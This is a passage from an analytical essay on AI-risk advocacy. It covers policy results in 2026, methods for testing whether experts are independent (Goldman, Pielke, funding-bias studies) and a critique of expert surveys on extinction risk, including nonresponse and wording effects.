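Advocates might also have helped cause the public's fear of AI. Fortune (2025) reported Sacks's claim that Open Philanthropy's money was behind much of the public hostility to AI. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concerns. If Sacks is right, a researcher who treats public opinion as an alternative explanation to lobbying will underestimate the advocates' influence, because some of it worked through public opinion. Testing his claim would require polls comparing similar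 people who had and had not seen the advocates' videos and advertisements. Forlini notes that hostility to AI grew while the administration was campaigning to reduce it, so spending on a message does not guarantee that the public will accept it.

### Which proposals succeeded in 2026

Policy in 2026 followed some of the advocates' proposals, though rarely in the binding form they wanted.

| Proposal | Advocates' position | Result in 2026 |
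|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors for AI companies | For | Six companies agreed, with no law to enforce it |
| Government approval before the release of powerful models | For | Occasional controls by the executive branch, with no licensing law |
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | Leading groups against | Not enacted |
| International slowdown | Many for | Rejected by Trump |
| Ban on superintelligence | Some for | Bill announced in the Senate, not enacted |
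| Local limits on data centres | Mostly a separate cause | Passed in most local votes |

The second row is the most surprising. Leicht describes American policy as "a licensing regime by executive fiat", draconian at times and otherwise hands-off. This policy is closer to what advocates have sought since 2023 than anything Congress has passed, yet it comes from an administration that treats effective altruists as an enemy. Officials worried about cyberattacks could have arrived at such controls on their own. The letter from Trump supporters that Humans First organised in May could also have helped, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

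Advocates did better at blocking a policy than at passing one. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the American system strongly favours existing policy. Most proposals of any kind fail, so the lack of a federal preemption law is weak evidence of the advocates' power.

It can be hard to tell whether advocates got what they wanted, as with the Great American AI Act, a draft bill proposed in 2026 by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have turned the most ambitious state safety laws into federal law, with stronger enforcement and more money for the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have blocked many state laws on AI development. Leicht reports that leading safety groups rejected the bill, and that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the preemption of state laws without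 mentioning the safety provisions.

If the bill had passed, the same groups would have scored well on safety rules and badly on preemption, and their overall score would have depended on how much each issue mattered to them. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the campaign may have frightened off co-sponsors, but that the bill would almost certainly have failed anyway. He attributes the groups' position partly to the alliance that defeated the moratorium in 2025. Most of its members would never have traded away state laws for narrow safety rules, which, on his account, limited what x-risk advocates could accept a year later.

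## Testing whether an expert's judgement is independent

Advocates can persuade a government whether or not they are right about AI. Most officials and voters cannot check the technical evidence, but they can ask whether an expert's judgement is independent, meaning that different evidence would have led her to a different conclusion, whoever paid her. Nobody can observe what she would have concluded from different evidence, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

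In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) gives the best-known account of those signs. He lists five things a novice could go by when two experts contradict each other: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

### What a novice can see

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but he can watch how she argues. If she rebuts each of her rival's points and the rival never answers hers, she probably knows more than the rival. Goldman warns that quick, polished answers are poor evidence of expertise, because coached witnesses give them too.

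Credentials show that established experts thought someone had mastered the field, but don't help much in testing whether that person's judgement is independent. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who warn that AI could cause human extinction, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who dismisses the warnings.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, though using them seems to require already knowing the right answers. He replies that a layperson who can't answer a question today may easily be able to answer it later. Only an astronomer can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody there on the day will be able to tell. Someone who keeps getting such questions right in advance must know something about the subject.

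A novice can't easily check a forecast of extinction from AI in time for the result to be useful, so they have to look at experts' smaller forecasts. Some famous ones were wrong. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them. LeCun said in January 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but language models were soon answering such questions correctly. Hinton overestimated AI and LeCun underestimated it, but one forecast each is far too few to rank them as forecasters.

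Some philosophers doubt that novices can assess experts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that trying to work out which expert is more reliable won't dependably take people from doubt to a better-justified judgement. This is a good reason not to expect a firm answer about whom to believe, but a novice can still find out which parts of a claim rest on evidence and which rest on the expert's word.

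### Eight questions for one claim

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. contrasted the issue advocate, an expert who narrows officials' options towards the one she favours, with the honest broker, who sets out the options and leaves the choice to the officials. Pielke accepts both roles but objects to experts who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

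Goldman's criteria and Pielke's distinction, with a few further checks, give a procedure that a non-specialist can apply to a single claim:

1. Which part of the claim is an estimate, and which part is a recommendation?
2. What evidence would change the expert's mind, and did she say so before the evidence came in?
3. Has she published results that she would rather not have found?
4. How does she answer her best-informed critic?
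5. Where did the experts who agree with her get their opinion?
6. Which of her earlier forecasts can anybody now check?
7. Who pays her, what does she own, and whom would she disappoint by changing her mind?
8. Can someone outside her organisation check the data?

People with similar fears about AI can want different laws. In 2023 RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licences for advanced AI, while Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed them. An expert on neural networks has no special authority on whether a licensing agency would protect the public or the largest companies.

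One test of independence is whether an expert holds unwelcome results to the same standard as welcome ones. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta. The company's researchers reported benefits to users' well-being using a lenient threshold for statistical significance, p < 0.1. Joint studies with academics on possible harms in the 2020 election used a stricter standard, correcting for the number of tests. One study found 2.6 percent fewer votes for Trump among people who left the platform, with p = 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it. The researchers did not count this effect as significant, though it would have met the threshold used for benefits. Both standards are defensible, but a company that uses the lenient one for benefits and the strict one for harms will look better than it should.

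The last question can take years to answer. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero describes a Japanese study of second-hand smoke that an industry consultant published in 1995 as its sole author. E. Yano, one of the original investigators, had kept the data, and ten years later he reported that the consultant had left out data that did not fit and that the full set changed the conclusion.

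### How much twenty experts count for

Agreement among experts is persuasive only if they could have disagreed. Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and an expert would endorse it 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent if it were false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds by 80/20 = 4, so the novice should be 80 percent confident. If a second, equally reliable expert who worked separately also endorses the claim, the odds are multiplied by four again, and the novice should be 94 percent confident.

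If the second expert merely repeats the first, the novice should stay 80 percent confident. Goldman proves this for blind followers and then for partial ones. A follower who agrees with the leader 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, adds nothing if he is as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right. To add anything, he must have some ability to recognize her mistakes.

A standard result in statistics shows how quickly shared sources reduce the value of a crowd. If *n* experts estimate the same quantity with errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent experts:

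$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

The correlations in this table are invented for illustration.

| Correlation between experts' errors | 20 experts count as | 200 experts count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding 180 experts adds almost no information. Agreement doesn't reduce the value of their judgements if they agree because they are all right. But an outsider can't observe errors about a future event, so he has to guess the correlation from what the experts share, such as teachers, funders, data and a favourite argument. X-risk advocates share much of this, and so do sceptics who all learned their case from LeCun.

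### What funding did to findings in medicine

The clearest evidence that money goes with conclusions comes from health research. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. People with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of the 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking is not harmful. Barnes and Bero also considered each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, but only ties to the industry predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (95 percent confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

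The British Medical Journal's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with industry ties were 88 times more likely to find no harm. That figure is an odds ratio, which people often misread as a ratio of probabilities. In the paper, 94 percent of reviews by authors with industry ties found no harm, against 13 percent of the others, so the reviews with ties were about seven times as likely to find none. Odds ratios are much higher than ratios of probabilities when one group is nearly unanimous. The confidence interval around 88 is so wide because only about two reviews with industry ties found harm.

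Effects in drug research are smaller. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, found that manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

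Sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on the usual checks of method, and did better on blinding (hiding from participants or researchers who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. A reader who suspects a sponsor's influence should therefore compare a paper's summary with its findings, as well as look for mistakes in the method.

Other studies fall between these or above them. Goldman cites one on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a sevenfold difference in nutrition research. This range is too wide for readers to apply a standard discount to a paper based on who paid for it.

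### Donors with a cause and companies with a product

None of these studies can measure whether philanthropic funding also biases conclusions, because they compared industry funding with all other funding. The cancer study used nonprofit funding as its baseline.

Dustin Moskovitz does not sell a product whose sales depend on fear of AI, although he did invest early in Anthropic. A funder's commitment to a cause can still distort research. Bero expects public-health groups to emphasise harm because that encourages regulation, just as industry plays harm down. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a funder shapes a field by paying sincere researchers who already hold convenient views, without interfering in their work. Those researchers win promotions and prestige, and then choose the next generation. A donor with a cause could do this as easily as a company.

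Tobacco companies went much further than selection. Their lawyers chose which projects to fund, and at a research institute in Germany that Philip Morris bought in 1970, executives decided which findings to keep secret. No comparable documents about AI-risk donors are public. The tobacco documents became public only through whistle-blowers and lawsuits, so the lack of them here is reassuring but not conclusive.

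Researchers at AI companies are closer to the medical cases, since their employers have a product. Gnewuch (2025) reports in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* that industry's share of funded AI papers rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to over 11 percent in 2020, and that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that technology companies generally require their scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements and to get approval before publishing.

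A reader can't correct for the bias from a company's money without knowing its direction, which is harder to tell with AI companies than with cigarette makers. A cigarette maker always gained from a finding of no harm. An AI company might gain from a finding that its models are safe, from a warning so alarming that investors believe the models are powerful, or from rules that small rivals can't afford to follow.

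Sceptics have employers and investments too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article whose 17 authors called for more evidence before governments commit to strict rules on AI. Five had for-profit ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and another was Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of the start-up World Labs, who had opposed California's SB 1047. The article should have disclosed these ties, but anyone who used Li's start-up to predict her later advice would have been wrong. She went on to help lead the group whose advice shaped SB 53, the successor to SB 1047.

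### A field that recruits the worried

Selection can fill a field with worried people even if nobody pays them to worry. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 computer science graduates fear extinction from AI. If 30 percent of the worried graduates and 1 percent of the rest go into AI safety, the field gets 30 worried members and nine others. Then 77 percent of AI safety researchers fear extinction, compared with 10 percent of the graduates, even though nobody has learned anything new about the risk. If the original 100 were worried for reasons unrelated to the evidence, the figure would be 77 percent whether or not the danger was real.

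In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the field sustains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that the same overlapping communities recruit the field's members and produce its knowledge, which makes its moral convictions hard to separate from its factual claims. A student might read about extinction on a forum, get career advice there and later win a prize from people who use the same forum. Anyone who stopped worrying would have less reason to continue at each step.

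The usual reply is correct that every field selects people who think it matters. Few people become volcanologists because they consider volcanoes harmless, and researchers who study discrimination by algorithms mostly expected to find some. But volcanologists also get regular correction, because they can see whether a predicted eruption happens, and a scientist who keeps ordering needless evacuations loses the trust of the people she evacuates. AI safety researchers get this kind of correction about the behaviour of existing models, but much less of it about extinction.

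One way around the problem is to give more weight to people who entered the field for other reasons and changed their minds later. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades before he left Google to warn about them, so recruitment can't explain his fear. But relying on examples like his introduces another bias, because famous scientists are more likely to make the news when they become alarmed than when they become less worried.

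### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026) is a good test case for the procedure. It examines whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

They estimate that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years, and that this could set off such an explosion. They recommend that governments require companies to report on their automated research, consider placing outside auditors inside the companies, and develop ways to slow the process.

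The argument turns on whether better AI speeds up research faster than new ideas become hard to find. Chan and colleagues model the quality of AI software, *A*, and the amount of research labour, *E*, as:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here *λ* measures how much extra researchers help and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so *E* grows in step with *A*. Progress then accelerates if *λ/β* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The paper cites central estimates of this ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. With the average values, *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months, but if the gap between *λ* and *β* were half as large, it would take more than two and a half years.

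The paper reports unwelcome results fairly well. Two of its three 90 percent intervals extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, where progress would fade. It acknowledges that its estimates are probably too high in one respect, because they come from years when computing power was also growing fast. It also describes the evidence on computing power as mixed and reports no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. However, the intervals are in an endnote and the bias is in a supplement. The abstract is bolder than the body, which calls its extrapolation to months-long projects by mid-2028 "tentative". Cochrane found a similar gap between results and conclusions in sponsored drug studies.

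The 22 authors all signed one analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 22 independent judgements would be. The estimates of *λ/β* come from a single earlier study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Ho also commented on the paper. The figure that AI writes over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code comes from a company report that Clark co-wrote. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) offers a separate model, in which making AI cheaper to run is not enough, because the tasks that AI can't do eventually hold back everything else. This is useful independent work on the theory, but its evidence that AI already speeds up research comes from Anthropic's report and one from OpenAI.

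Four of the authors work at least partly for OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, and another works for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The paper lists these employers but has no statement of funding or competing interests. Reporting rules and auditors would burden the companies, which suggests that their employees are sincere. But a claim that the companies are close to explosive progress would please their investors.

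The paper says what would change its estimate. It says a software explosion is impossible if research experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, and that companies could release data that would help to settle this. It doesn't say what finding would be a reason to drop its recommendations, which rest on the explosion being possible and the stakes being high. The advice to collect more data would make sense under almost any estimate. The advice to develop ways of slowing research depends on how much delay is worth, and a computer scientist's view on that deserves no special weight.

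The authors are mostly advocates by Pielke's test. They list many options and warn that a government could use its new powers to favour one company, but they don't include the option of leaving AI research alone. A careful reader could find this evidence sufficient to accept their case for more data, but wait for that data before accepting the rest.

### The same questions for Yann LeCun

LeCun thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that fears of extinction are therefore misplaced. He also argues that machines would have no drive to dominate people unless someone built it in. He recommends that governments regulate uses of AI and leave research alone.

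Until late 2025 he worked for Meta, which opposed SB 1047, so his dismissal of extinction risk suited his employer. His pessimism about language models did not, because Meta was spending heavily on them. He then founded a company that pursues a different approach to AI and now benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. But he already held that view before he founded the company, so the company can't be the source of it.

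LeCun has some independent support from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who quarrelled with him for years and reached a similar view of language models through psychology. Marcus nevertheless asked the Senate in 2023 to regulate AI, so their agreement supports LeCun's estimate but not his recommendation.

LeCun does worst on the question of what would change his mind. His remark about the table was an unusually clear test, and language models passed it. He could fairly answer that his argument never depended on that example alone. In that case, an official should ask him which task would change his mind, and write down his answer before anyone tries the task.

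### What advocacy costs, and what an interest proves

Scientists often fear that recommending a policy will damage their credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017 by showing each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements from a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain finding to support for a specific policy. His credibility was about equally high for five of the statements and fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Even then, trust in climate scientists as a group did not change significantly.

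Taking sides in an election seems to reduce trust more than recommending a policy does. In an experiment published in 2023, Floyd Zhang told some participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden. Trump supporters who heard this trusted the journal much less, asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines and lost some trust in scientists generally. An AI researcher who recommends safety tests is probably in a similar position to Kotcher's scientist. One who appears in a super PAC's advertisement is closer to *Nature*. Both experiments measured what audiences believed, so they don't show whether a scientist who keeps or loses trust is judging independently.

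An expert's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but Goldman's reasoning about odds also explains why that interest can't refute it. Suppose an expert's employer requires her to make a claim whether or not it is true. Her statement is then equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't shift the novice's odds in either direction. Clark's position at Anthropic is a good reason to want an outside count of the code that AI writes there, but the 80 percent figure may be accurate.

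Even the tobacco industry was sometimes right. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed second-hand smoke in the early 1990s, the companies attacked its choice of studies and its statistics. Bero reports that some of their criticisms were valid and that the agency revised its report in response. The revisions improved the report, though the volume of the industry's comments probably delayed it. The agency still classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen.

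## What surveys of AI experts show and who answers them

If fear of extinction from AI came only from a lobby, researchers outside that lobby should not share it. Surveys can test whether they do, but the results depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded.

The most quoted surveys come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that is part of the x-risk network. Open Philanthropy has funded it, and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges her team's ties to the AI safety community. Without naming the funders, she argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the team has little reason to please them, because money for such work is easy to find and much of it goes to paying respondents.

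### The AI Impacts surveys

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could contact who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered $50 for a reply, and 2,778 people (15 percent) took part. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) notes that individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

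AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the same question, the median was now 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. Across all three versions of the extinction question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

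The last column of the table gives the year by which respondents thought machines had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median risk | Mean risk | Even chance of such machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 16.2% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 18.3% | 2042 |

The doubling of the median in 14 months overstates how much opinion moved. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as slightly more than half give at least 10. The mean rose by only about two points. The response rate also fell by a third, so part of the change could come from different people replying. However, the answers predate the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026, which may have worried researchers further.

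### What a 5 percent median means

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean adds them up and divides by the number of people, so a few very high answers can pull it far above the median. Suppose nine researchers give these percentages:

$$0,\ 1,\ 2,\ 5,\ 5,\ 10,\ 20,\ 40,\ 60$$

The median is 5 and the mean is about 16, close to the real figures for 2023. If the most worried researcher changed her answer from 60 to 100, the mean would rise to about 20 and the median would stay at 5.

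Journalists often confuse the median with the mean. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called the 5 percent median an "average estimate", and IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* called it the mean, though the mean was three times as high.

IT Brew also asked whether 5 percent was good or bad news. A sceptic can say it shows that the typical researcher thinks humanity will almost certainly be fine, while an x-risk advocate can say that no regulator would license a power station with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone nearby. Both read the number correctly, but the sceptic is asking whether the disaster will happen and the advocate whether it is worth preventing. Respondents could hold both views at once. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed report on the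 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, and that nearly half of that 68 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

It is also unclear how much of the 5 percent refers to extinction. The question covers permanent disempowerment too, and AI Impacts concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of respondents' estimates. A politician who says that experts see a 5 percent chance of everybody dying is therefore misreporting the survey.

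### How the wording changes the answer

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed its question about extinction. The surveys show that wording matters a good deal. One version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. This is one of several ways AI could cause such a disaster, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Yet in 2023 the median answer to this version was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the general question. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but naming a cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine.

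Answers about dates depend even more on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task, and asked others how likely this was by certain years. The answers implied a wait of 17 years in one group and 34 in the other. When they asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116.

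The largest wording effect comes from Ezra Karger and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events. They gave some respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". These respondents' estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage.

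Some respondents may write "5 percent" when they mean "hardly any". Grace replies that someone who thought the risk was one in a million would round it to 0 or 1, not 5, and that loose use of "5 percent" can't explain why many researchers answered 10 or 50. People who said they had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. These replies are reasonable, but a test on AI researchers would settle the question better than arguing about what they probably meant.

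### Surveys by other teams

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and published the results in 2025. In an open question about their main concern, only 3 percent named existential risk, Portfolio reports. The response rate was 4 percent. AI Impacts, which has an obvious interest in defending its own survey, says the team excluded about a fifth of completed surveys and was not transparent about how it chose whom to invite.

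The two results are compatible because the questions differ. A researcher can think extinction has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something she sees every week. The same ordering appears in the fourth AI Impacts survey, where 83 percent thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 percent thought so about powerful AI with badly set goals. In these surveys, then, extinction is not most researchers' main worry. The results don't settle whether it should be a government's main worry, since a government might reasonably spend more on a rarer and much larger disaster.

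Answers to general questions about whether AI will do good are also hard to compare. The Pew Research Center, which is outside the x-risk network, found in 2025 that 56 percent of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of people who work on AI and language technology, found that only 33 percent of practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. Neither result is much evidence about extinction risk, but together they show how much measured "expert opinion" depends on which experts a team contacts.

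In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AI that improves itself. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4 percent found it very plausible that such AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8 percent found it not at all plausible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what appears to be the same poll and reports that more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. Even if Cybernews had chosen the 103 researchers at random, the 30.4 percent figure could be about nine points too high or too low.

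Some samples consist of people who already care about AI risk. A Delphi study for MIT surveyed 272 experts, who answered anonymously and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they gave 18 kinds of AI risk a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. A catastrophe could also mean $100 billion in losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause. The study helps compare one risk with another, but it doesn't show whether ordinary AI researchers fear extinction.

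*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much self-selection can affect a survey's results. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question, and their median answer before the event was around 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure for 2023. Palisade Research's video interviews with current and former staff of AI companies have the same weakness. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports, admits they are not representative.

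### The people who did not reply

In 2023, 85 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted did not take part. A reader of Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. Arithmetic shows how much damage this could do. Suppose 15 percent of a group reply and 40 percent of those hold some view. If none of the others hold it, the true share is:

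$$0.15 \times 0.40 = 0.06$$

If all of the others hold it, the true share is:

$$0.06 + 0.85 = 0.91$$

Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, the true share could be anywhere from 6 to 91 percent. For the fourth AI Impacts survey, the share who see at least a 10 percent risk could be anywhere from about 5 to 95 percent. The University College London result is weaker still, because with a 4 percent response rate, the share whose main concern is existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 96 percent.

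Neither extreme is likely. The share in the 40 percent example would fall to 20 percent only if about 16 percent of the researchers who didn't reply held the view, well under half the rate among those who did. That is possible if worried researchers are much more willing to take part, so it would help to have evidence about why people replied.

AI Impacts made it hard for researchers to decide whether to take its survey based on their views about extinction. The invitation to the 2023 survey described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Ninety-five percent of people who started the survey finished it, and 95 percent or more answered each type of question that mentioned extinction. If unworried researchers disliked such questions enough to avoid the survey, more of them should have quit when the questions appeared.

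Committed safety researchers probably did reply more often, but there were not enough of them to produce the result. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Suppose all of these people held the view in the example. Removing every one of them would lower its share from 40 percent to:

$$\frac{40 - 10.3}{100 - 10.3} \approx 33\%$$

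AI Impacts also looked only at respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was again 5 percent. This is the best evidence that committed x-risk advocates did not produce the headline figure. But although these respondents are the least likely to have taken the survey because of its topic, they have hardly considered it, so their 5 percent may be little more than a guess.

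The team also looked up public details about many non-respondents. Women took part at about two-thirds of the usual rate and generally expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the group. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often and gave higher risk estimates, so their underrepresentation probably lowered the result. This check can correct for sex or place of study, but it can't show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply than otherwise similar colleagues.

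Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive AI progress than company staff. If that holds more widely, a survey with more company researchers might have found more concern. But the sample was small, and the project came out of a training programme for AI safety researchers.

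A better check would be to pick nonrespondents at random and offer them far more than $50, as Grace herself suggests. Suppose AI Impacts offered $400 each to 400 of them, 60 percent replied, and 35 percent of those who replied held the view. Then between 21 and 61 percent of all the original nonrespondents would hold it, depending on the views of the 40 percent who still hadn't answered. Adding the original replies would narrow the range for the whole group from 6–91 percent to about 24–58 percent, plus some sampling error. Paying the 240 who replied would cost $96,000, about what AI Impacts spent on respondents in 2023.

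### Specialists against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Open Philanthropy has also funded, compared specialists with superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. In a 2022 tournament, FRI paid 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks to debate for several months. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The debate had barely narrowed the gap. IDM's article on the Delphi study cites the tournament's estimate as near 3 percent, which is only the specialists' figure.

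The experts in this tournament were less independent than the authors whom AI Impacts contacted. About two-fifths of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with about a tenth of the superforecasters. But the superforecasters had built their track records on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, not on unprecedented events decades away.

FRI then tried to find the source of the disagreement. In an adversarial collaboration, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading and discussing the case. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. By the end, each group could explain the other's arguments, so misunderstanding was evidently not the main problem. They differed more over how quickly the world changes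 and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. They were much closer about the distant future, where the sceptics gave substantial odds to a very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years.

FRI's more recent panel mostly forecasts AI progress and its effects. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagree widely with one another. When asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, they gave a median probability of 60 percent, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter gave at least 81 percent and another quarter no more than 30 percent.

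In late spring 2026, FRI also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. A Bloomberg column, which Insider.gr published in Greek, drew on FRI's surveys to argue that AI will "probably not" kill us all, though it called the odds worryingly high.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be checked yet, but some shorter-term forecasts can. In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025, a result that both groups, especially the superforecasters, had thought very unlikely.

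AI Impacts' respondents have been wrong in both directions. Researchers in the later surveys expected 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey to take longer than the 2016 respondents had. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents brought forward their date for machines outperforming people at every task by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. That date had moved by only one year in the previous six. At least one of those two dates must be badly wrong, and the current one might be too.

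These results are a good reason to give specialists more weight than superforecasters on how fast AI will improve, but a weaker reason to do so on extinction, which also depends on how people and governments respond. When FRI checked its 2022 participants' early forecasts, those who had been more accurate were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than the rest. The scores so far are therefore little help in deciding which group to believe about the risk.

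### How widely researchers share the concern

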